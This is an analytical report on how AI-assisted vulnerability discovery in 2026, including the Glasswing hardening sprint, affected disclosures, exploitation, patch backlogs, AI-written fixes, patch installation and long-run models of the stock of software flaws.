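|---|---|---|
| The firm's own team | 4 | 32 |
| Outsiders | 18 | 54 |
| Unknown | 7 | 30 |
| All | 29 | 116 |

Internal finds rose eightfold, the clearest sign in the study that the model produced new discoveries, but they account for only about a third of the overall increase. Finds by outsiders tripled, and Mosk attributes most of that growth to people who weren't credited in any record in 2024. Some outsiders may have worked for other organisations with Mythos Preview, including Anthropic, while independent researchers had only public models. If many of the newcomers were independent, part of the apparent effect of Glasswing came from a wider increase in AI-assisted searching that happened to concentrate on the most widely used software.

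### Where the outside researchers went

Large vendors run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for valid reports of flaws. A vendor with a strong model can find the same flaws first, which might drive these researchers out of the work. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had at least one credit in 2024.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code were as likely as before to be active in a given month. Compared with researchers who had never worked on that code, they reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities in it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. If this holds up, a sprint that covers only the largest vendors still helps some of the rest, because it frees people to search software that the sprint missed.

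The effect is small for each person. The 981 researchers who did more than half of their 2024 work on Glasswing firms' code each report, on average, about one fewer flaw in that code every two years. Their reports on it were already declining gradually during 2025, so part of the fall may be unrelated to the model.

### Fixing did not slow, for the flaws that reached the record

Finding more vulnerabilities could overwhelm the people who write patches. Mosk looked for this in reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and records when it sent each report and when the fix came out. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing vendors took no longer to fix these flaws than before, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. He also checked four Linux distributors that had no access to the model, including Debian and Red Hat. Their median time to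 ship a fix for a Glasswing firm's vulnerability stayed at one day.

Both tests count only vulnerabilities that someone fixed and published, so they miss any backlog of unfixed findings. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, while Anthropic's partners had found 10,000 severe flaws in about their first month. The two groups aren't the same, and some of the 10,000 may be in internal systems and never get a CVE record. Even so, the difference is large enough that Mosk thinks the bottleneck may be fixing unpublished flaws.

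His data also do not show whether or when users installed a patch, so the study measures how much vendors disclosed and fixed, not how secure the software on people's machines became. Nor does it estimate the total number of latent vulnerabilities. A firm that published 100 flaws a month instead of 30 has removed more, but nobody knows the total, so we can't tell whether it removed most of them or a small fraction.

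### Did attackers lose anything?

The plan's supporters want the sprint to take flaws away from attackers, and Mosk's most striking result seems to show this happening. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities no later than a month after publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

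Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months. Before the launch, these made up 1.9% of the roughly 340 vulnerabilities the firms published each month. If total disclosures rose by two thirds and the exploited ones stayed at 6.5, the share would drop to 1.1%. It would drop only because the firms had published more flaws that nobody was attacking, which Mosk calls dilution.

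If defenders had fixed flaws that attackers were about to use, the number of exploited flaws should have fallen. It stayed constant, so the fall in the share of flaws exploited is weak evidence that the sprint denied attackers anything.

It is also weak evidence that the sprint failed. The count covers flaws published up to May, only two months after the launch, and exploitation is so rare that the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. Mosk argues that attackers developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch, so a real benefit would show up later. If a vendor fixes a flaw that a criminal would have discovered in 2027, the 2026 data won't show the benefit.

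The results on zero-day exploitation, where attackers are already using a flaw when it becomes public, are more hopeful. The chance that a Glasswing firm's vulnerability was already under attack at publication fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese ones, as one would expect if the Glasswing firms were finding flaws before attackers did.

However, dilution affects this figure as well. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because someone notices an attack, whereas flaws that a model finds by reading code have almost never been attacked. Adding thousands of flaws found by scanning therefore lowers the zero-day share even if attackers' behavior doesn't change. The number of zero-days stayed at about four a month. Mosk concludes that the model found flaws nobody was yet exploiting. Defenders have to find such flaws to get ahead of attackers,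 but finding them doesn't prove that defenders are ahead.

The comparison with Chinese products is particularly weak. In the months Mosk could follow for long enough, attackers exploited eight vulnerabilities in Chinese products within three months of publication, against 59 in Glasswing firms' products. Researchers also tend to notice attacks on Chinese routers and cameras late, at a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing products. Mosk treats the decline as suggestive, not established, for a different reason. With only 13 Glasswing firms, his standard errors may make the estimates look more precise than they are.

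There is better evidence on a different worry, that publishing so many flaws would help attackers. Publicly available exploit code for Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. A standard system for predicting exploitation rated the new flaws about as dangerous as the old ones. Yet attacks did not rise to match, at least in the first three months after publication. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable targets from a longer list. If he is right, attacks could rise once AI agents remove that limit.

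Garrity uses a similar figure to argue that the danger of Mythos-class discoveries was exaggerated, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities he traced to Anthropic. But only about 1% of all vulnerabilities are exploited within two or three months of publication, so we would expect about four cases among 442, and the difference between two and four is too small to mean much. The rate would also be low if defenders were patching dangerous flaws in time, so it doesn't show that the flaws were harmless.

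### The rise in CVE records

The rise in published vulnerabilities extends well beyond Glasswing's firms. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI can do in vulnerability research, counted 39,638 CVE records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly figure went from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October and was still rising. The 13 firms in Mosk's study published only about 9,000 vulnerabilities between April and September, so most of the increase of about 50,000 came from elsewhere.

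Six of the organisations that issue CVE records account for two thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. Oracle was not a launch partner, but in Mosk's data it went from 28 vulnerabilities a month before the launch to 719 between June and September, more than any Glasswing firm. It may have gained access to Mythos Preview through one of the groups Anthropic did not name, or it may have used other models.

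The new records are also more serious, with 56% rated high or critical between July and October 2026, up from 46% in 2025. The rise appears even within the same issuers and the same types of flaw. Part of it continues an older trend, since the share among a fixed set of issuers was already climbing by about four percentage points a year, but in 2026 it climbed by eleven. Some of these flaws had been in the code for a decade or more.

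Nobody can yet reliably measure how much of this increase is due to AI. Vulnerability records naming an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 between January and October 2026, when they made up only 2.4 to 2.8% of the total in each quarter. Lbath and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because most records name no tool. They found that AI-credited flaws were about as severe as others from the same issuers. The timing of the increase fits the arrival of capable models, and a jump this large has no other obvious explanation.

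Attackers as a whole have not sped up either. Among flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of the CVE record, the median delay has been two to five days in every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have absorbed a larger number of more severe findings without falling behind, or that attackers may not yet be using these models at scale, or not in ways the catalogues capture.

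Vulnerability records that vendors and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8 times, while records issued by third parties, which had been growing faster since 2022, rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained most from AI-assisted discovery so far, which is consistent with the eightfold rise in internal finds at the Glasswing firms. Others have gained too. Among records that name a finder, the number of different people and teams credited rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits went to finders who had never been credited before. Most of these newcomers presumably used models that anyone, including attackers, can buy or download.

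## How much of what is found gets fixed and installed?

Finding a vulnerability makes software safer only once someone has fixed it and the people who run the software have installed the fix. Until then, an attacker can still exploit the vulnerability.

Someone else may also find the flaw before it is fixed. Researchers at RAND estimated in 2017 that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, and the custom of giving maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published depends on that rate staying low. The estimate may be out of date, because many people now run similar models over the same code. Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language behind many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. The Linux kernel's maintainers now ask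 people to treat any bug they find with an AI model as already public. Defenders also duplicate each other's work. VulnCheck noticed that several fixes in Anthropic's public ledger seem to predate Anthropic's reports, and that the security company AISLE had supplied a fix for one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

### Where reports wait

Among large efforts, Anthropic's scanning of open-source code has the most detailed public count of each stage. Anthropic (2026) reports that, as of 2 November 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the maintainers of 680 projects, about 1,900 after a firm's review and about 3,200 without one. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports and released fixes for 629, which is 12% of the flaws reported and less than 2% of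 those flagged.

The first queue is for triage, in which a reviewer has to reproduce the bug, judge its severity and write a report that a maintainer can act on. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how fast it discloses bugs. The firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review. Maintainers already knew about some of those, but Anthropic hadn't reported many others because it lacked the capacity.

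Reported bugs then wait for maintainers to patch them. Anthropic reported in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, a pace that becomes hard to manage when hundreds arrive together. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They also can't tell in advance which reports deserve the time. The share of reports that turn out to be real has ranged from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL.

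Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, attribute the pile-up to costs. Each accepted fix requires generating candidate reports, checking them, preparing a patch with tests, and the maintainer's review and release work. A model makes the candidates very cheap, but the other steps mostly take hours of skilled work, which open-source maintainers often do for free. Cheaper candidates can even raise the total cost if many are wrong, since somebody has to check each one.

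Releasing the fix takes further work, because a maintainer has to test the patch against the rest of the program and often adapt it for older versions still in use. Vendors usually bundle fixes, and the bundles are growing. By May a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in early November that major vendors now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Larger bundles remove more flaws at once but give the people who install them more to test.

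In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that it was too early to judge. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's count for 22 May as 1,596 reports and 97 fixes. Anthropic said the number of recorded fixes was low because most reports were still inside the 90-day window, some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. More than five months later, the 90-day window no longer explains much. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of that group. Unannounced fixes could raise that figure, though nobody knows by how much.

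### Which reports get fixed

Anthropic's low share is typical of reports that outsiders send in bulk. Lbath and colleagues collected the results of several programmes, including some that predate AI models.

Google's OSS-Fuzz continuously tests open-source projects and fits into their developers' own routine. Google's expert research team Project Zero, its AI agent Big Sleep, and a smaller AI-based effort called FuzzingBrain each send a short list of chosen reports. The automatic tester syzbot sends the Linux kernel's developers thousands. Anthropic's scanning and Patch the Planet, run by the security firm Trail of Bits, also work in bulk.

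| Programme | How reports arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz (2021, within 90 days) | In the project's own routine | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero (2019–2021) | Short list | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep (to October 2026) | Short list | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain (to February 2026) | Short list | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot (2019–2023, within 90 days) | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
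| Patch the Planet (to November 2026) | Bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm (to November 2026) | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly (to November 2026) | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Lbath and colleagues note that the programmes differ in their targets and in how valid, severe and old their reports are, so the fix rates alone don't show that Anthropic should send fewer reports. Big Sleep's 94% fix rate covers 87 reports, few enough for Google to press for a fix on each one. Anthropic sent nearly 60 times as many, some of them only days before fixes were counted.

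Reports sent directly may include false alarms, and most describe minor bugs that a maintainer may sensibly ignore. In May, the model rated only 175 of the first 1,129 as high or critical. The 5% figure therefore doesn't mean that 95% of dangerous flaws stay open. The 25% figure for reviewed reports is more worrying, because Anthropic gives priority to serious findings there and a security firm has already confirmed each one.

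Companies do much better with their own code. Anthropic said in May that business customers had used its public Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed from its reports by November. Anthropic's explanation is that businesses were fixing code they owned, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026 alone. It had connected the model to its existing system for testing, removing duplicates, tracking bugs and releasing updates, so a finding could go straight to someone paid to deal with it.

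For the two-step plan, this means the same model can harden a browser quickly but leave a volunteer-maintained library almost unchanged. Browsers and other commercial products also contain many such libraries.

### Why the time to fix looks steady

These shares seem at first to conflict with Mosk's finding that Glasswing vendors took no longer to fix reported flaws after they got the model. Lbath and colleagues found similarly steady fix times over a longer period. In their sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which Mosk also used, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

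Like Mosk's test, this median leaves out any backlog. Suppose a vendor receives 100 reports one year and fixes 60 of them, typically in 100 days. The next year it receives 500 and again fixes 60, typically in 100 days. The median is the same, but 440 of the second year's reports remain open, compared with 40 of the first year's. A steady median is good evidence that vendors still fix the reports they choose to fix at the usual speed.

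The recipients of the reports also differ. The Zero Day Initiative deals mostly with companies that have security staff, and it gives them 120 days before it may publish, so they have a strong reason to handle its reports first. Anthropic's reports go to hundreds of open-source projects, many of which have no paid staff.

There are small signs that fixes are getting slower in some places and faster in others. The Zero Day Initiative's median reached 148 days in the most recent quarter, the highest in the series and past its own deadline, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. Chrome's developers have become faster, fixing flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report named an AI system as the finder, they took only 16 to 26 days, perhaps because such reports often come with a reproducible test.

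### When findings arrive faster than repairs

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, gives a simple condition for when a backlog grows. In simplified notation, the number of usable findings that reach the repair team each month is

k × θ × f × U

where U is the number of latent vulnerabilities, f is the share of them that ordinary tools find in a month, k is how many times faster AI finds them, and θ is the share of findings that are valid and worth acting on. If this number is larger than the team's monthly repair capacity, μ, the backlog grows by the difference. The tipping point is therefore k = μ / (θ × f × U).

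Suppose a company's software has 2,000 latent vulnerabilities. Ordinary tools find 1% of them a month, or 20, and half of those findings are usable. The team can repair 30 a month, so it easily keeps up. A backlog forms only if discovery becomes more than three times as fast (k = 3). With a model that finds flaws eight times as fast, 80 usable findings arrive in the first month and the backlog grows by 50. Fewer findings then arrive each month because fewer latent flaws remain. The table shows the position after a year, excluding vulnerabilities introduced by new code.

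| Case | Usable flaws found | Fixed | Known but unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools, 30 repairs a month | 114 | 114 | 0 |
| AI finds 8 times as fast, 30 repairs a month | 632 | 360 | 272 |
| AI finds 16 times as fast, 30 repairs a month | 877 | 360 | 517 |
| AI finds 8 times as fast, 60 repairs a month | 632 | 632 | 0 |

Going from 8 to 16 times the speed produces no extra fixes in the first year, only a longer list of known flaws. Doubling the repair team fixes 272 more flaws. The sprint helps in every case, since even the overloaded team fixes three times as many flaws as it did with ordinary tools. But once the team is fully occupied, a better model adds little unless it also helps with repairs.

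Anthropic's open-source reports seem to be past the tipping point. Between 22 May and 2 November the company sent 3,491 more reports, about 150 a week, while maintainers released 532 more fixes, about 23 a week. The number of unfixed reports rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Many of the direct reports may not be usable in Faghani's sense, so the reviewed ones are a fairer test. About 1,400 of those were unfixed in November, compared with at most 467 in May, the total Anthropic had sent by then.

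In Faghani's model, a long queue does further harm because an overloaded team gets worse at choosing what to fix first. He treats triage as perfect until findings exceed the team's capacity to sort them, and as worse the more overloaded the team becomes. At a moderate setting, a team with twice as many findings as it can sort triages half as well, which doubles the modeled exposure from the same backlog. The exact formula is his assumption, but a dangerous flaw can clearly get lost in a long list.

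He then simulated break-ins spreading across a network of 260 systems, with AI finding flaws eight times as fast as before. A few hubs in this network connect to many other systems. He compared doubling repair capacity with segmentation, which means dividing a network so that a break-in in one part can't easily spread. He modelled segmentation as a 60% cut in the strength of the links.

| Defence | Backlog | Risk score | Time steps until 20% is compromised |
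|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled repair capacity | 0.33 | 0.657 | 2.4 |
| Segmentation | 0.88 | 0.828 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.623 | 2.4 |

The risk score adds up the compromised systems, weighted by importance, so lower is better. Doubling repair capacity beat segmentation on all three measures, and adding segmentation to it lowered the risk only a little further. Faghani writes in his abstract that segmentation can reduce the spread of break-ins more than faster repair in networks with hubs, but his figures for such a network don't support that.

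Faghani invented the inputs and asks readers to treat the results as qualitative, so the numbers are weak evidence about any real company. We also don't know whether doubling a repair team costs more or less than cutting the links between systems by 60%. Segmentation has one practical advantage that the simulation doesn't capture, which is that a hospital can isolate a scanner whose manufacturer will never issue a patch.

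### Patches written by AI

If repair is the limit, one remedy is to have models write the patches too. OpenAI has done this on its own systems through its Defense Factory, a continuous operation that grew out of its internal sprint. According to OpenAI, its agents wrote every patch. They reproduced each problem in an isolated copy of the service, tested the patch there, and checked that normal functions still worked. People reviewed the consequential changes. The company closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day and later rolled back 0.53% of the fixes.

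Much of the work was sorting the findings. Agents identified 37% as duplicates, and OpenAI paused routing issues to teams until it had improved that step. Building test environments was another constraint, because it is impossible to tell whether a flaw is real when the service being tested is missing a component. OpenAI could solve both problems because it owns the code, the test machines and the servers where the fixes are installed. The payments company Ramp had similar conditions. Its agents fixed about 100 issues in six days with human review, according to OpenAI's playbook for other companies.

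OpenAI's 0.53% rollback rate also doesn't count every faulty fix, because a company rolls back a fix only when somebody notices that it causes trouble. A patch that removes just part of a vulnerability causes no trouble, so it can stay in place for years. In a 2017 study, about 7% of 4,080 human-written security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. We can't tell from OpenAI's rollback rate whether its agents do better.

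Lbath and colleagues describe the evidence from outside OpenAI as mixed. Maintainers merged all the Linux kernel patches that one agent, PortGPT, submitted, but these adapted existing fixes to older versions, which is easier than writing new ones. Maintainers have merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet but fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. Reports that come with a patch seem more likely to lead to a fix than reports alone, though this may be partly because the programme writes patches for the simpler bugs. Security researchers at 1Password reported in August 2026 that model-written patches for complex new vulnerabilities are often "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects". In one benchmark, a model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities.

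A maintainer still has to read every patch, and a plausible wrong patch takes longer to reject than an obviously wrong one. Automatic checking may help. On one benchmark, a model's verdict on a fix agreed with a careful human review 85% of the time. That would be accurate enough for sorting patches but not for accepting them unread.

### Getting the fix onto the machine

When OpenAI expanded its defensive programme, it presented deploying patches as a more pressing problem than discovering flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery*. The best recent figure for companies comes from Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, cited by Lbath and colleagues. In 2025 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting. Security teams should deal with these flaws first, so the share for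 ordinary flaws is probably lower.

A study published in 2019 found that a patch for software on company computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of them. A 2015 study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines found that patches reached half of them in 27 days when the software updated itself silently, and in 41 days when users had to act. Both studies predate the current surge in patches, so they aren't a guide to 2026. They do suggest that automatic updates help but aren't enough on their own.

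A typical report takes about 100 days to fix. If installation still takes six months, the whole process lasts more than nine months, which is longer than the defenders' window, the estimated eight months by which open-weight models trail the frontier. Hospitals take 491 days just to apply a critical update, about twice the length of that window.

Patching is difficult for a different reason in power stations, water plants and factories, where software controls physical processes. Operators often wait for a planned shutdown before they change the software, and they must be sure the new version won't stop a pump or a turbine. Some equipment is so old that its maker no longer issues patches. Governments advise operators to isolate such systems. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for this advice as weak because nobody has measured the outcome, but it is hard to see what else an operator could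 do quickly.

A successful sprint gives installers more patches to handle. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to get ready for patches that will fix decades of accumulated flaws. Luta Security, a firm that advises on handling vulnerability reports, argues that the advice to "patch faster" doesn't work when the queue is ten times as long as last year's. It recommends exposing less software to attack and getting better at spotting intruders who arrive between a patch's release and its installation.

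### What attackers exploit now

Attackers rely heavily on flaws that already have fixes. According to Luta Security, Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches in 2025, up from 20% in Verizon's previous report. This was the most common way in for the first time. In the vast majority of cases, a patch existed but the victim hadn't installed it.

The NCSC made a similar point about AI on 24 November 2026. It had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents, but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) explains how organisations can protect themselves.

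"Weaknesses" is broader than "vulnerabilities". The NCSC's examples include a forgotten key and an unprotected API (a connection through which programs exchange data), and a vendor's patch would fix neither. So the statement is strong evidence that attackers don't yet need new flaws, but weaker evidence that late patching is the main reason they succeed. It also covers only what one agency has seen. These AI tools are noisy and easy to detect, while a quiet attacker with a zero-day would be less likely to appear in the count.

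According to the security company Mandiant, the first observed attack on a flaw in 2018 and 2019 came an average of 63 days after the patch. By 2023 the gap was 5 days, and for 2025 Mandiant estimates minus 7, meaning that the average first attack came a week before the patch. When attacks come before the patch, the only defence is to find and fix the flaw first, which is the purpose of a hardening sprint. But a minority of flaws that attackers used long before anyone noticed can make the average negative. The average also covers only the first attack on each flaw, and many victims are attacked later, when they could have installed the patch.

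Attackers can also quickly work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. In demonstrations, Mythos Preview turned public fixes into browser exploits within hours, and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only what was public when each one came out. A sprint that fixes a thousand old flaws is therefore almost pure gain for someone who installs updates the same day. But if a hospital is slow to install them, anyone with a good model can reconstruct flaws that perhaps nobody knew about before the sprint, while the hospital's systems still contain them.

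That danger was still mostly a forecast in early November, when experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws discovered. If attackers' limited capacity was the reason, as Mosk suggested, it may not hold them back for long, because the NCSC describes the tools behind the autumn's attacks as fast, exhaustive and cheap to run at scale. The tools use cheap open-weight models or access to commercial models that criminals resell illegally. Both would remain available after a halt to frontier training, so those who install patches slowly would stay exposed until they had installed the ones from the sprint.

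## Do the gains wear off as code changes?

Even if every user installs every fix from a hardening sprint, programmers keep changing the software, and some changes introduce new vulnerabilities, as the 2010 rewrite in FFmpeg did. A hardened program therefore gets weaker unless defenders keep removing flaws. How fast it weakens depends on how many new flaws programmers add each year and how quickly defenders remove them.

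### The stock of flaws and what refills it

Older models of vulnerability discovery often assume a fixed pool of flaws that testers gradually empty. Faghani uses a pool that refills, because companies keep releasing new code, upgrading the libraries they depend on and changing their configurations. A simplified version of his equation is

dU/dt = η − λU

Here U is the number of latent vulnerabilities. The introduction rate, η (eta), is the number of new vulnerabilities that enter the software each year. The removal rate, λ (lambda), is the yearly rate at which defenders find and fix each latent vulnerability. Faghani models finding and fixing separately to track the repair backlog. In the simplified version, a long backlog appears only as a low λ.

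When the stock is large, defenders remove more flaws than programmers add, and the stock falls. It settles at η/λ, where additions and removals are equal. If it starts at U0, then after t years it is

U(t) = η/λ + (U0 − η/λ)e^(−λt)

In an invented example, a program has 1,000 latent vulnerabilities, programmers add 100 a year, and λ is 0.1. Defenders also remove 100 a year, so the stock is stable, and the average flaw survives for ten years. A one-year sprint raises λ to 2, which cuts the average survival to six months. At the end of the year about 179 flaws remain (50 + 950 × e^−2). The table shows what happens next.

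| After the sprint | One year later | Five years later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders keep sweeping at the sprint's rate (λ = 2) | 67 | 50 | 50 |
| Defenders keep sweeping at a quarter of that rate (λ = 0.5) | 187 | 198 | 200 |
| Defenders return to their old rate (λ = 0.1) | 257 | 502 | 1,000 |
| Defenders return to their old rate and new code brings in twice as many flaws (η = 200) | 352 | 895 | 2,000 |

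If defenders return to their old rate of removing flaws, half of the gain disappears in about seven years. If new code also brings in twice as many flaws, the stock of flaws passes its original level after six years. The sprint would still have been worth doing, because without it the doubling would have raised the stock to about 1,390 after five years, instead of 895. The sprint's advantage over ordinary work alone shrinks at the rate λ, however fast new flaws arrive, because that work would eventually have removed the same flaws.

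Defenders who continue at only a quarter of the sprint's rate keep nearly all of the gain. Sweeping can use existing models, so a training halt need not stop it. But somebody has to pay for the computing and for the people who check and fix the findings, and any limits on the use of existing models have to leave maintainers with access. If they don't, the software ends up in one of the last two rows of the table.

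The equation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) instead models the discovery rate as a power law, which drops steeply at first and then has a very long tail. Testers find the easy flaws early and others only after a very long time. Of the four search methods in the model, a simple fuzzer stops finding flaws after a few months, while the other three still find new ones after ten years. A real sprint would therefore probably leave more than 179 flaws, most of them hard to find. Attackers with the same tools would also have difficulty finding them, though a stronger model might succeed.

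The equation also assumes that every fix works. If 7% of the fixes in the example left a flaw, as in the 2017 study of human-written patches, the sprint would end with about 201 flaws instead of 179. Bad fixes are therefore a minor problem unless hurried or automatic patching makes them much more common.

### Sparse and dense vulnerabilities

The example started with 1,000 flaws, but nobody knows how many any large real program has. Security researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether the number is small enough for fixes to deplete. The security analyst Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, terms that others still use. Each fix noticeably reduces the danger if they are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense.

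This is because an attacker usually needs only one flaw. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance each year of finding any given flaw in a program. With 1,000 flaws, the chance of finding at least one is 99%, and fixing one flaw, or even a hundred, hardly changes it. With 179 flaws the chance is 59%, and with 50 it is 22%. Clearing 821 flaws in the sprint therefore lowers the attacker's chance by 40 percentage points, and clearing the next 129 lowers it by another 37. Continued sweeping after the sprint reduces the risk much more than the number of flaws it removes would suggest.

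Whether a program's flaws are sparse also depends on how good attackers are at finding them. If cheap AI tools raised the attacker's chance of finding each flaw from 0.5% to 5%, 50 remaining flaws would give a 92% chance of finding at least one. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) cites the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, who argues that most software was never well protected. Attackers left it alone because experts who could find flaws were scarce and spent their time on more valuable targets. Automated discovery removes the protection that this scarcity gave, though it also lets defenders scan their code before they release it. This favours a halt, because new models would further raise the attacker's chance of finding each flaw, although attackers could still make more use of existing models.

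If finding and fixing security holes makes software better, people should find fewer holes as a program ages. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla could not rule out that the rate of discovery in any given program stays constant for long periods. He did not prove that fixing holes was useless, but he could not see the improvement that so much work should have produced. He also counted the attacks on unpatched systems that follow a hole's publication as a harm.

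Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter reported the opposite result for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had audited their code for years. They followed it through fifteen versions over 7.5 years. To separate old flaws from new ones, they identified the code that was already there when the study began, which they called "foundational". They found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which foundational vulnerabilities were reported was falling, though slowly. The median foundational vulnerability survived for at least 2.6 years, which corresponds to a λ of at most about 0.27.

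New code was no safer than old code. At the end of the study, 61% of OpenBSD's lines were foundational, and they contained 62% of its reported vulnerabilities. The newer code therefore had about as many reported flaws per line, although people had had less time to search it. OpenBSD seems to have improved because its developers fixed flaws in the old code, not because they had learned to write safer code. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. They also concluded that both programs grow more secure with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

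By contrast, *M-STAR* (2018) analyzed security advisories for Debian, a collection of thousands of programs, and found that the rate of new vulnerabilities was stable, with signs of an increase. The paper compares finding vulnerabilities to cutting the tip off an iceberg, which then rises a little.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The number of flaws people find in a year depends on both the stock and how hard they search (λU in the equation). If twice as many people search and the number of reports stays level, the stock has halved. The search for flaws in Debian grew a great deal before 2018, so a flat count is compatible with a shrinking stock. Clark, Frei and colleagues found in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) that factors outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than the software's own quality does. A count of reports is therefore poor evidence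 about the stock unless we know how much people searched.

Vulnerability counts also miss flaws that nobody has found. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) describes adding a networking feature to OpenBSD in November 1998 that compared two numbers incorrectly. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found the mistake about 27 years later. Provos added the feature during the period Ozment and Schechter covered, so the decline they measured can be real and still leave flaws like this in place.

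### What the 2026 proof shows

In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) approached the question through theory instead of counts. He used results from the theory of computing, including Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide every interesting property of every program. He found little support for the idea that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is limited. Spring reasons that finding and removing the remaining vulnerabilities would make sense if there were few of them. Since he thinks there are many, he recommends distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks.

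*Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) goes further and offers a formal proof that software vulnerabilities are infinite in number. The proof uses a 622-line C program called the Vulnerability Factory, which starts with eleven functions, each containing one classic flaw. Each run writes and compiles a new module with five more flaws, and the sizes and limits in each module differ slightly from those in every other. After k runs there are 11 + 5k flaws, each of which would qualify for its own CVE record under the counting rules. Since k can grow without limit, so can the number of flaws.

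The proof shows that no finite database could list every vulnerability in all possible software. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos go too far in saying that it also settles whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. That dispute is about how many flaws programmers have accidentally left in a browser or an operating system, and a machine built to produce flaws is no evidence about that. In the equation, the Factory adds five flaws per run and nobody fixes any, so its stock grows forever but is finite at any moment. The two concede that defenders may still be able to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular, well-engineered program. A hardening sprint only requires that the stock in particular programs be finite and that defenders be able to find and patch it.

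Their phrase "vulnerability abundance" means the share of each kind of flaw among all the flaws in the world's software, found and unfound. That idea is more useful to defenders because the shares depend on which programming languages people use. A language can make some kinds of flaw impossible, so defenders may be able to stop those kinds from entering software at all.

### Is the surge running out?

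If a sprint is using up a limited stock of flaws, the number found should rise sharply and then fall. In the invented example, defenders who sweep at λ = 2 remove flaws at a rate of 2,000 a year at first, about 360 a year after one year and 135 after two. The rate then returns to about 100 a year, its level before the sprint, because in the long run defenders can't remove more flaws than programmers add.

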